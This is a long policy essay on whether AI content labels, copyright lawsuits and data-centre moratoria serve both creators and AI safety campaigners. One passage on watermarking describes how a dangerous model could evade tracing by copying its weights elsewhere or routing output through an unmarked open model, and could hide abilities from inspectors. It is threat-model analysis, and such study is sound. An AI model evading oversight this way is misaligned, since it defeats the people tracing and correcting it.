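Deezer labels AI tracks, keeps them out of its recommendations, and refuses to pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent. Withholding royalties probably matters most to someone who uploads thousands of songs and has a program play them, because that person doesn't need human listeners. Deezer's figures on listening and fraud don't show how much each measure contributes.

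YouTube limits payment too. In July 2025 it renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and clarified that the rule covers mass-produced videos. Channels that break it can lose their share of advertising revenue even if their videos stay up. Creators may still use AI, and a channel that makes many near-identical videos without AI can also lose this revenue. YouTube separately labels some realistic AI videos. The Texas Tribune (2026) found its "Altered or synthetic content" notice on a parody that showed Donald Trump as a baby.

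The payment rule avoids the hardest problem with labels, which is that they show how something was made but not how good it is. An illustrator who spends weeks on an AI-assisted picture gets the same label as a content farm, but only the content farm depends on being paid for bulk output. There is little public evidence of how much mass-produced video the rule has deterred.

### Political ads as a test of disclosure

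The US midterm elections of November 2026 showed how disclosure works when the people making AI content have a reason to avoid it. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted $137 million of this spending up to 11 October (*GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*, 2026).

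Political advertisers have spent at least $137 million on 220 ads made at least partly with AI, and only 27 percent of those ads carried a disclaimer, according to Greenwood (2026) in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. Some of the ads without a disclaimer were harmless. The uses of AI ranged from replacing stock footage of a handshake to inventing a candidate's words, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. An ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed the Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a made-up monologue on God and gender.

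The share of AI ads with a disclaimer fell as the ads became more common. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* found a disclaimer on 48 percent of the 33 ads then known. By early September, 31 percent of 164 ads had one, according to the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The researchers added 187 ads to their list between May and October, and judging by the percentages, only about 43 of those had a disclaimer.

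The true rate of disclosure may be even lower. The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI ads partly by searching for disclaimers, so it can find labelled ads much more easily than unlabelled ones that look real. It also uses news reports, which may counter this bias by drawing attention to the most deceptive unlabelled ads, but they would still miss ads that nobody recognised as AI.

It would be wrong to conclude that over 70 percent of the ads broke the law. No federal rule requires a disclaimer, and the state laws have large gaps:

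- **Timing.** Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, and PolitiFact found groups publishing AI ads about Talarico months earlier.
- **Intent.** Many laws apply only to media meant to harm a candidate or deceive voters. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* gives the example of a California candidate named Pratt, who posted unlabelled AI videos that may have been lawful for this reason.
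- **Free speech.** A federal court blocked much of a California law on political deepfakes in 2024, partly because it would have restricted satire, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) reports that a similar law in Hawaii also fell on free-speech grounds.

Enforcement was slow even where a law clearly applied to AI ads. Oregon has required candidates to disclose AI in campaign ads since 2024. The law's first test case concerns Jonathan Lockwood, who posted a series of AI videos while running for Congress. OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, reported in July that officials were still investigating. Lockwood had already lost the primary by then, so a penalty would do little for the voters who saw the videos.

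Public disapproval did not stop campaigns either. Greenwood cites a survey in which 95 percent of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Rafferty (2026) reported in *Scripps News poll* that 43 percent of voters polled in October said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign. That figure is hard to interpret because people who are still fooled don't know to report it.

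### Does a label make AI less persuasive?

Clear labels on all of those ads might not have stopped them from misleading voters. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that the misinformation in an ad may influence voters even when they recognise the ad as AI.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 percent of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the arguments were. The word "expert" may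 have given the AI some authority, so a label without it could have a larger effect.

Labels do seem to affect trust in bare factual claims. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made people slightly less likely to believe a headline or want to share it, whether it was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a label saying "false". The two studies probably differ because readers can judge an argument for themselves but have to take a headline on trust. If so, labels offer little protection against an AI that argues well, and they slightly reduce trust in accurate AI-written news.

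### What safety campaigners would gain

Labels would help AI safety most directly by making AI output traceable. Häggström argues that one way a model could cause a catastrophe is by acting through people. It would do much of this with messages, voices and forged documents. If the major developers marked all their output and platforms checked for the marks, platforms might discover early that one model was running a network of fake people. Investigators could also tell whose model it was.

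However, watermarking would work best while a model runs on its developer's own computers, where it is least needed because the developer can keep complete logs of what the model writes. These logs are far more informative than a watermark, so the mark mainly helps outsiders, who would otherwise depend on the developer to report the problem. If the model copied its weights to another computer, it could run there without the watermarking software. It could also pass its messages through an open model that adds no mark. Oregon politicians and music fraudsters already have reasons to evade much simpler rules, and a system capable of taking over the world would presumably think of these workarounds.

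Many dangerous actions would also leave nothing for a platform to label. An AI that breaks into a power company's network sends commands and code, which the public doesn't read. Code is also hard to watermark, because a program often works only if particular words appear in a particular order, so the watermarking software has few chances to nudge the model towards the green list.

Better public information is a more modest benefit. Governments may one day have to decide quickly whether a recording of an AI system attacking people is real. A fake could cause a panic, and officials could dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Signed records from cameras would help with both problems. They would also help with the cynicism Ridout fears, in which voters stop believing anything. Better information would help people make decisions about AI, but it wouldn't make any particular decision more likely.

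Labelling laws may also give regulators practice for enforcing safety tests. Article 50 requires developers to build a technical feature into their systems, and European authorities now have to check that it works and fine companies that leave it out. They will need working relations with the companies and staff who understand the models. Both would help if they later had to enforce safety tests. California's rule for model-hosting websites is perhaps the more interesting precedent, because it controls which models people may distribute. Safety campaigners who worry about dangerous open models might want a similar rule that tests whether a model is dangerous.

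Experience enforcing AI content labels would only partly carry over to extreme risks. An inspector can check for a watermark by generating a few hundred pictures and running a detector over them, but a model that hides a dangerous ability may pass any test the inspector can think of. Delays could also matter more. European lawmakers easily extended the deadline for existing systems to add their marks by four months, which did little harm, but the same delay to a safeguard against losing control of AI might matter a great deal. The transparency duties that some laws impose on frontier developers are closer to what safety campaigners need.

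None of these benefits changes what a model can do. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) tells its clients that Article 50 requires transparency about AI but does not restrict AI itself. The developer of a superintelligence could mark all the text, images and music it produced and comply fully with the article.

The rules also don't slow AI development by making it less profitable, as scasper hoped crude restrictions would. Adding a watermark costs a frontier developer very little. Platform payment rules mostly hurt content farms, which contribute little to the revenue that pays for frontier training.

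For the same reason, Barnett's worries about restrictions designed for other purposes hardly apply here. Labels don't take training data away from alignment researchers or hold back compute that could later produce an overhang. Safety campaigners can support them with almost no harm to their own aims, as long as they don't count a labelling law as progress on reducing extinction risk.

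## Would copyright limits on training data slow dangerous AI?

Copyright claims interest safety campaigners more than labelling rules do, because they concern the material a model is trained on, while labelling rules apply only to what it produces. Frontier models are trained on enormous amounts of other people's writing, pictures and music, as are the cheaper models that produce much of the slop. If creators could withhold their work or charge a high price for it, developers might have to train new models more slowly.

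### What creators want and how they pursue it

Creators want companies to ask before training on their work, and to credit and pay them. Many sue under existing law. In the United States, most of these cases depend on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

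Other owners sell licences or opt out. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access to mine them for data, unless the owner has reserved the rights. For online works, this requires a notice that software can read. Opting out takes little effort, but it doesn't affect models already trained on the work, and an illustrator can't attach a notice to every copy that someone else has posted. Some creators therefore want new laws. We Are Better Than This, a British campaign by five children's-book illustrators, promotes a petition asking the government to protect creators' rights and make AI companies disclose their training data.

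As of early November 2026, US courts had not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). Copyright owners had brought dozens of cases by July (Reuters, 2026, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*), and Harfield (2026) counted eight new ones in November in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*. Two federal judges in California gave developers partial victories in June 2025, but each ruling depended on the evidence in its case (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*). In one of them, *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had argued their case badly. He suggested that other authors could win by showing that AI-generated books flood the market for human ones, in which case slop would be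 evidence of the harm.

Copyright owners won an important appeal on 29 September 2026, when a federal court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material from Westlaw, a competitor owned by Thomson Reuters (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026)). Ross had told the judges that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security (Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026)). However, Ross's tool did not generate text, as the law firm Sterne Kessler explains, and the court stressed that its ruling was not about generative AI. Lawyers expect other parties to test the court's reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

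European rulings have been mixed. In Britain, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and in November 2025 the High Court rejected its remaining copyright claim. The court did find Stability liable for trademark infringement in some generated images (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). Also in November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and that this was unlawful copying. Neither court banned training, and the British case suggests that a developer can escape a strict national law by training elsewhere.

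The largest payout so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2024 lawsuit by the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Judge William Alsup found in summer 2025 that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). That August, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, four times the usual legal minimum, and owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the works by April 2026.

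Authors will not receive all of that money, because the publisher usually takes half where a publishing contract is still in force. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and could receive about $21 million, which has annoyed many authors. Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027, and appeals filed in August could delay the payments to authors.

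The settlement also leaves a lot undecided. Authors kept their claims about what Claude writes and about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025. A hundred authors and publishers who opted out filed their own suits. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* pointed out that the case set no precedent for other developers because the parties settled before a trial.

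### The case for funding the lawsuits

Remmelt Ellen, a safety campaigner in touch with artists, data workers and journalists, proposed in 2023 that people worried about extinction should help pay for such lawsuits. New AI laws might take years, but Ellen thought companies that scrape the web were already breaking copyright and personal data laws. Lobbyists can water down a bill about AI risk before it passes, while a company that is sued can only try not to lose.

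Ellen also thought lawsuits would shift power, because companies would have to answer to the people they had harmed and could no longer scrape data for free. The model was the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that sued one coal plant after another over whatever violations it could find. Creators and the AI ethics researchers who support them were short of money, while safety campaigners had wealthy funders. If the campaigners helped the creators and researchers, they could achieve something neither side could manage alone, and might ease the hostility between them. Ellen hoped the first cases would become a template for others under employment, product-safety and environmental law.

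Several readers objected that these tools were poorly targeted. One pointed out that laws that compensate people after they are harmed are poorly suited to a system that might become dangerous suddenly, perhaps inside the company before anyone deploys it. The same reader observed that environmental law might move an AI from coal to nuclear power without making it any less dangerous. Another feared that nuisance lawsuits would alienate sympathetic people inside AI companies, whose help safety campaigners also need.

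Lawsuits can also backfire by creating bad precedents. Ellen acknowledged this risk and wanted to prepare a European case carefully, having seen technical mistakes in an early American suit. Bad precedents can emerge even when plaintiffs do well. The suit against Anthropic led to the largest known copyright settlement in US history, but also to a ruling that training on books is lawful. Other judges don't have to follow Judge Alsup's ruling, but developers can cite it in every later case.

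One reader defended the proposal by comparing it to a lawsuit against a coal plant. An environmental group wants to stop the plant, and local residents are suing because it would spoil their view. The residents don't care about carbon and would be satisfied if the company built the plant somewhere else. The reader argued that the group should support them anyway, because the suit costs the company money and delays the plant, other sites are hard to find, and the company might give up.

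This is a good reply to anyone who thinks allies must share an ultimate aim. But it works only if the lawsuit is a serious obstacle. If the company can easily afford to pay the residents, the group will have helped them get compensation for their lost view, but the plant will still open on schedule.

### Can copyright make training too expensive?

Anthropic's finances suggest that it could pay its $1.5 billion settlement with authors without buying fewer chips. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), so the settlement cost about as much as a month of compute. It is also only about a quarter of one percent of the planned spending that Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Mowshowitz (2026),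 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same filing as showing roughly $800 billion in compute commitments and $131 billion on hand.

Licences for individual collections cost less. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year, roughly what Anthropic spends on compute in one day.

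But a much larger bill is possible. The settlement covered 482,460 works, while Mills puts the number of pirated books that Anthropic stored at over 7 million. Many of the rest were excluded because their owners had not registered the copyright in time. At $3,000 each, 7 million books would cost $21 billion, which is more than a year of compute at the 2026 rate. US law also allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or about $72 billion for the works in the settlement. A jury would be unlikely to award the maximum for every book, but a tenth of that total would still have been almost five times what Anthropic paid.

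The small risk of an enormous verdict may therefore restrain developers more than the settlements that lawsuits usually produce. Safety campaigners who fund these lawsuits are betting on an unlikely outcome. It becomes less likely as companies learn to avoid piracy, because on Alsup's reasoning, a company that buys a copy of each book may train on it. Seven million books at $20 each would cost $140 million, or about three days of spending on compute.

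The case also caused little delay. Anthropic continued to train and release models during the roughly two years between the first complaint and final approval. One of Ellen's critics, who expected superintelligence soon, had asked whether any case would finish within the 6 to 12 months they thought necessary. Ellen replied that the critic's alternative, a worldwide pause, would take even longer. It took from 1946 to 1968 to agree on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, even though people had seen photographs of what those weapons did.

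A court order to stop using a model would be a far greater obstacle than damages, because a rich company could pay damages and keep using the model. US copyright law allows judges to order infringers to stop. But the Anthropic settlement did not take any model out of use, and plaintiffs who mainly want payment have a reason to drop their demand for such an order when a company offers enough money.

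### Could developers manage without the data?

If courts forbade all training on unlicensed work, developers would still have a good deal of text. In 2025 the research group EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Small models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama models of similar size from 2023. This doesn't show that a frontier model could be trained without unlicensed work, since larger models need much more data. But developers could add licensed books and news archives to the free material, and the largest companies can afford many licences.

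Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is material produced by another model. Microsoft's phi-1.5, a small model from 2023, learned mainly from synthetic textbooks. When a reader raised that work, Ellen thought that licensed textbooks might be enough for a fairly good chatbot, but doubted that such a model could match ChatGPT's range. Synthetic data is also a way around the law. The output of a model that has already learned from millions of novels passes on some of what it learned, and a rule that covers only future copying of novels may not apply to that output.

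The third substitute is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. For example, a developer gives a model a programming task, runs the code it writes, and adjusts the model so that successful attempts become more likely. The developer still needs some text to train the model to read and write first, but after that the model can improve without training on more books.

AI developers rely less on human examples where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Those skills help AI do AI research, which is what many safety campaigners fear most. Developers rely more on human examples for fiction and illustration, because a computer can't check whether a story is moving or an illustration is charming. A strict data limit might therefore leave AI noticeably worse at fiction but almost as good at building its own successor. Some novelists would welcome that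 result, but it is close to the opposite of what safety campaigners need.

Barnett also worried that if Congress let companies train commercial models only on very permissively licensed material, such as public domain works, talking to the resulting model might feel like talking to someone from another era. US copyright in older published works lasts 95 years, so in 2026 that would mean someone who had read nothing published after 1930.

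This is an exaggeration, because US government documents are in the public domain and Wikipedia and a lot of computer code are openly licensed. A real model of this kind would be up to date on programming and official statistics, but much of its information about private life would come from very old novels. Nobody knows whether it would be harder to align, which was largely Barnett's point.

Data limits could also hinder safety research more directly. Independent groups such as EleutherAI depend on open datasets, and researchers who can see a model's training data have a better chance of working out why it behaves as it does. Lawsuits give developers a reason to keep that data secret, because authors could use a published list to identify whom to sue. Meta named the datasets behind its first Llama model, including a collection of pirated books, but did not disclose those behind the second.

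Good drafting could avoid much of this. The EU directive already has a separate exception for research organisations, which copyright owners can't opt out of. The disclosure law that the children's-book illustrators want could even help safety researchers. If developers had to disclose what was in their training data, outsiders could check whether a model had been trained on detailed material on making pathogens, for example, as well as whose picture books had been used. This is a more promising shared demand than higher damages, because it could help safety campaigners even if it didn't slow developers down.

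High licence fees, by contrast, would mainly favour the largest companies. If the data for a competitive model cost $1 billion, Anthropic would pay about what it spends on compute in three weeks. Most start-ups never raise that much. A pause like the one Trazzi's marchers asked for would be easier to arrange among three developers than among thirty, so some safety campaigners might welcome high fees. But the price of compute already keeps nearly everyone from building frontier models. Licence fees would mostly shut out small companies, universities and open projects, which are not close to building a superintelligence, and would leave more power with the companies that Futerman and McCoy blame for both sets of harms.

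### What would satisfy the creators?

Some of the largest creators' groups openly want AI to succeed, but on different terms. In January 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists and media organisations, launched advertisements under the slogan "Stealing Isn't Innovation". More than 700 people had signed up at the launch, according to PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* (2026). The Authors Guild, which invited its members to join, described the demand as an end to training on unlicensed creative work.

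In its launch statement, the campaign accused technology companies of endangering US jobs and economic growth, and warned that a flood of slop could cause "model collapse" and threaten American superiority in AI, according to Allegro's *“Stealing Isn’t Innovation” campaign launches* (2026). Model collapse is a progressive loss of quality that can occur when developers train models on the output of earlier models. Rare words, facts and styles disappear first.

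This is an argument for better AI, and it treats the American lead as worth protecting. Companies that want to avoid model collapse need a reliable supply of fresh human work, which the campaign's members sell. A safety campaigner who wants frontier development to stop could share the artists' anger about unpaid copying and still hope this argument fails, because if slop did make powerful models harder to train, the campaigner would see that as one of slop's few benefits.

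The campaign also cites the licences that AI companies have already bought as proof of a viable market for authorised use (IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech’s Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026)). IPWatchdog's later *A Response to Opposition of the ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign* (2026) argued that anyone who cared about independent artists would "create space for partnerships and deals". AppleInsider argued that the recording industry has no interest in protecting musicians from AI and only wants its share of the money. That is unfair to the many individual artists who signed, but it is a reasonable warning about what the industry might settle for.

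If AI companies had agreed to pay 5 percent of their revenue into a fund for creators, Anthropic would have paid about $814 million on its revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. That is 9 percent of what it spent on compute and infrastructure. The fund would be a victory for creators, and a few could make a living from it, but Anthropic could still train a more powerful model the following month.

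A royalty could even turn creators from allies of AI safety advocates into opponents. Those who received a share of AI revenue would earn more as the companies grew, and a pause in frontier development would threaten that income. Unions and publishers that had protested against AI companies might then lobby alongside them.

Ellen answered this objection by saying that creators want more than money. The ones Ellen spoke to wanted companies to ask for their consent, and many didn't want large models that could regurgitate their work to exist at all. These creators would be much harder to buy off, and they may be better partners for safety campaigners than the record companies are. But each owner can refuse only for their own work, and a developer needs a great deal of text but very little from any one person. If a novelist refuses, the developer loses only that novelist's books and buys from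 someone else.

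## Do limits on data centres serve both aims?

A developer can replace one novelist's books with another's in its training data, but it can't train or run a large model without data centres. Data centres are also big, noisy and easy to find, which gives people who have never heard of AI alignment reasons to object to them. Of the restrictions that might serve both groups, a moratorium (a temporary legal ban) on building new data centres has attracted the most support.

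### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill on 25 March 2026, calling it a "reasonable pause" for the safety of humanity (Office of Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

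Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* defines a site as an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests. The first covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. The second covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling, whether or not it runs any AI. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge objected in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that ordinary business and cloud data centres have these features too. AI made up only about a quarter of data centre workloads in 2025.

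The ban covers upgrades as well as new buildings, and it would stop projects already under way. The definition of a data centre includes its server racks, so replacing old chips with faster ones would probably count as an upgrade. That makes the bill much stricter than a ban on new buildings alone, which would let companies keep adding compute in existing ones.

The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and that did all of the following:

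- had the federal government review AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and do not threaten "the future of humanity", among other things;
- prevented AI from displacing workers, and shared the companies' wealth with the public;
- kept new data centres from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or harming the environment;
- let affected communities reject a data centre, ended subsidies, and required union jobs with strong labour standards.

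The first condition would give safety campaigners who favour regulation their main demand, and the second and fourth would give unions theirs. No condition mentions slop, labels or payment for training data. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez did cite sexual deepfakes in her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and the bill's findings quote a 2023 open letter's question about whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". But Congress could meet every condition without doing anything about the fake recipe sites.

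The bill would also require the Commerce Department, from the day it became law, to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country both reviews AI products before release and requires union labour in its data centres, so at first the ban would apply almost everywhere.

### The moratoria already in force

In March, the bill seemed unlikely to pass either chamber (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). States and towns moved faster. On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first statewide moratorium, which lasts up to a year (ABC11, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026) and applies to projects that need more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). The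 legislature had already passed a bill to expand the moratorium and write it into law (Yildirim, *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). In early December, that bill was on its way to Hochul (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026).

Other states have taken smaller steps. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott froze approvals for data centres seeking a grid connection until the state finishes an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). Oregon's governor asked the environmental regulator to pause permits, which amounts to a moratorium, according to DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*. By August, most states had at least one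 city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and backed restrictions in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Some Ohio towns banned all data centres, while others banned only those above 25 megawatts.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the same elections (Edwards, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, 2026). Two weeks later, leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Republican senator Josh Hawley had just urged his own party to act on a moratorium before it lost its majority (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026). A national ban is therefore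 more realistic than it was in March, though President Trump, who supports the industry, could veto it.

### From a blocked building to a slower model

Blocking a data centre slows the development of dangerous AI only if the company doesn't build it somewhere else, ends up with less compute, and cuts back on training frontier models. Each of these conditions can fail.

Many of the blocked projects might never have opened anyway. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch figures cited in *The war against data centers* (Pratt, 2026). For comparison, US companies are spending about $750 billion on data centre infrastructure this year, according to *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). Schneier and Sanders think that campaigns mostly defeat early, speculative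 proposals. Well-funded projects tend to survive. When officials in Saline Township, Michigan, a town of 3,000 people, voted to reject a site backed by OpenAI and Oracle, the developers sued and won a settlement that let them build.

Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, found that power shortages and other constraints were delaying more projects than moratoria were. Money may also run short, and a moratorium has no effect on a data centre that investors would have cancelled anyway. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, cite a forecast that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

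The last step is the most doubtful. Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about existential risk but defends data centres against their environmental critics, writes that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses. He knows of none that has been blocked locally. Most other data centres serve users, and a shortage of these makes AI slower and more expensive for the public while training continues. Masley considers this a bad trade for safety, because models keep improving while people have less chance to see what the models can do.

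Companies can also move compute between the two uses. If chips are scarce, a developer determined to stay ahead can ration customers' access and keep training. But it can't do this indefinitely, because customers' payments help fund the next model. Developers also need to run models to improve them, both for reinforcement learning and for the research that AI now does. A long shortage of ordinary data centres would therefore slow frontier development too, though probably by less than the same shortage at the training campuses.

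### How much delay would a ban cause?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, estimates that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, according to Masley. The estimate assumes that companies build none of the blocked data centres in other states, so the real delay would be shorter.

A year has 8,760 hours, so 5 to 10 hours is roughly a tenth of one percent of a year's progress. We can check whether this figure is reasonable against New York's order, which halted about $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). That is 1.3 percent of this year's $750 billion. If AI progress were proportional to spending on data centres, losing the full $10 billion in one year would delay progress by 117 hours, or almost five days.

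But developers would have spread the $10 billion over several years. If they took four, the ban removes $2.5 billion from one year's spending, and the delay falls to 29 hours. Progress also comes from better algorithms and training data. If new data centres account for a quarter of it, the delay is about seven hours, in the middle of Narayanan's range. The four years and the quarter are guesses, but only very different guesses would give a delay of months from a state ban.

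The same method works for a national ban. It multiplies a year by the share of new building that the ban blocks, the share of progress that depends on new building, and the share that companies can't replace elsewhere.

| One-year ban | New building blocked | Progress that depends on it | Rebuilt elsewhere | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state like New York | 0.33% | 25% | None | 7 hours |
| One state like New York | 0.33% | 25% | 80% | 1.5 hours |
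| Whole United States | 100% | 25% | None | 3 months |
| Whole United States | 100% | 25% | 50% | 6 weeks |
| Whole United States | 100% | 75% | None | 9 months |

The third column matters most for a national ban, and nobody knows the right number. A quarter may be too low, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need compute, and because compute replaces researchers' working hours as AI takes over more of the research. A quarter could also be too high, because a company that couldn't buy more chips would work much harder to get more out of the ones it had.

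The table also leaves out timing. New York paused permits, so its order affects data centres that would have opened some years from now. The federal bill would also stop half-finished sites and chip upgrades, so it would affect developers within months. It could last for several years if Congress failed to agree on the laws that would end it. A nine-month delay is valuable to someone who expects superintelligence in two years, provided that safety researchers or governments use the time well.

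### Where the data centres would go instead

Companies have already moved projects to avoid local opposition. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* reports that after residents in Memphis objected to one data centre, the developer moved it across the state line. The institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, sees this as a reason for a national ban. Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* argues from the same pattern that government control over the technology is "largely an illusion", because if one state doesn't build data centres, another will.

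The second argument is convincing for state limits, but moving abroad is harder than moving between states. Purser's main example in Asterisk is Singapore, which paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because of their demands on energy and land. Microsoft, Google and Amazon committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia instead. But Singapore is a small country with large neighbours, so its pause was more like a ban in one state than a ban across a large country.

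American companies might choose the Gulf states, which want AI to replace some of their oil income. Purser cites a projection that Middle Eastern data centre capacity will rise from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. In New York alone, data centres and other large projects seeking grid connections would need more than 12 gigawatts, according to Data Center Watch. Many of those projects are probably speculative, but the Gulf would still have to build far more than it plans to if it were to absorb a national American ban. Building there has also become riskier. The Washington Examiner's *States shouldn’t reap AI benefits without bearing costs* points out that a data centre was among the first targets in this year's war with Iran.

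The bill's export controls would close much of this route, because a building in Saudi Arabia is no use to a developer without chips. Purser objects that other countries would have to copy American labour and environmental policy to get chips, which would use up diplomatic influence that the United States needs for agreements on AI safety. Purser also argues that long-lasting controls encourage countries such as China to develop their own chips. This second problem grows with time, so the controls suit a pause of a year or two better than an open-ended one.

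Relocation could leave safety campaigners worse off. A government can inspect a data centre on its own territory, and the few enormous sites that frontier training now needs are easy to find. Masley warns that if a moratorium drove developers to spread their chips among smaller buildings or foreign countries, it would become harder to know who was training what.

### When overhang makes matters worse

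Barnett feared that a restriction would leave an overhang for developers to exploit when it ended. For example, suppose that without a ban, the compute in the largest training run would double every year, reaching eight times today's level after three years. With a three-year ban on new data centres, it stays at today's level, but factories keep making chips and developers store them. When the ban ends, developers install the chips and reach the eightfold level within six months.

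The most powerful model would then still arrive six months later than it would have without the ban. But developers would pass through the twofold and fourfold stages in weeks instead of spending a year on each. Researchers often discover how models misbehave by studying ones still too weak to do much harm, and they would have less time to do so. Competitors would also have had three years to catch up, so more companies might be racing at the end.

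Whether this is worse than having no ban depends on a few conditions:

- Developers have to be able to stockpile what the ban withholds, or get it quickly afterwards.
- The ban has to end suddenly.
- Safety researchers have to learn less from three extra years with existing models than they would have learned from watching models grow step by step.

The Sanders bill does fairly well on the first two. Chips go out of date quickly, so few companies would stockpile ones that they couldn't install at home or export. Factories would probably make fewer chips, and new sites would take years to build once the ban ended. If Congress ended it as the bill intends, developers would also face a government review before they released anything. The danger is a repeal without any of the safeguards, for instance by a new Congress that wanted growth. Developers could then quickly put new chips in existing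 buildings, with no review to slow them down.

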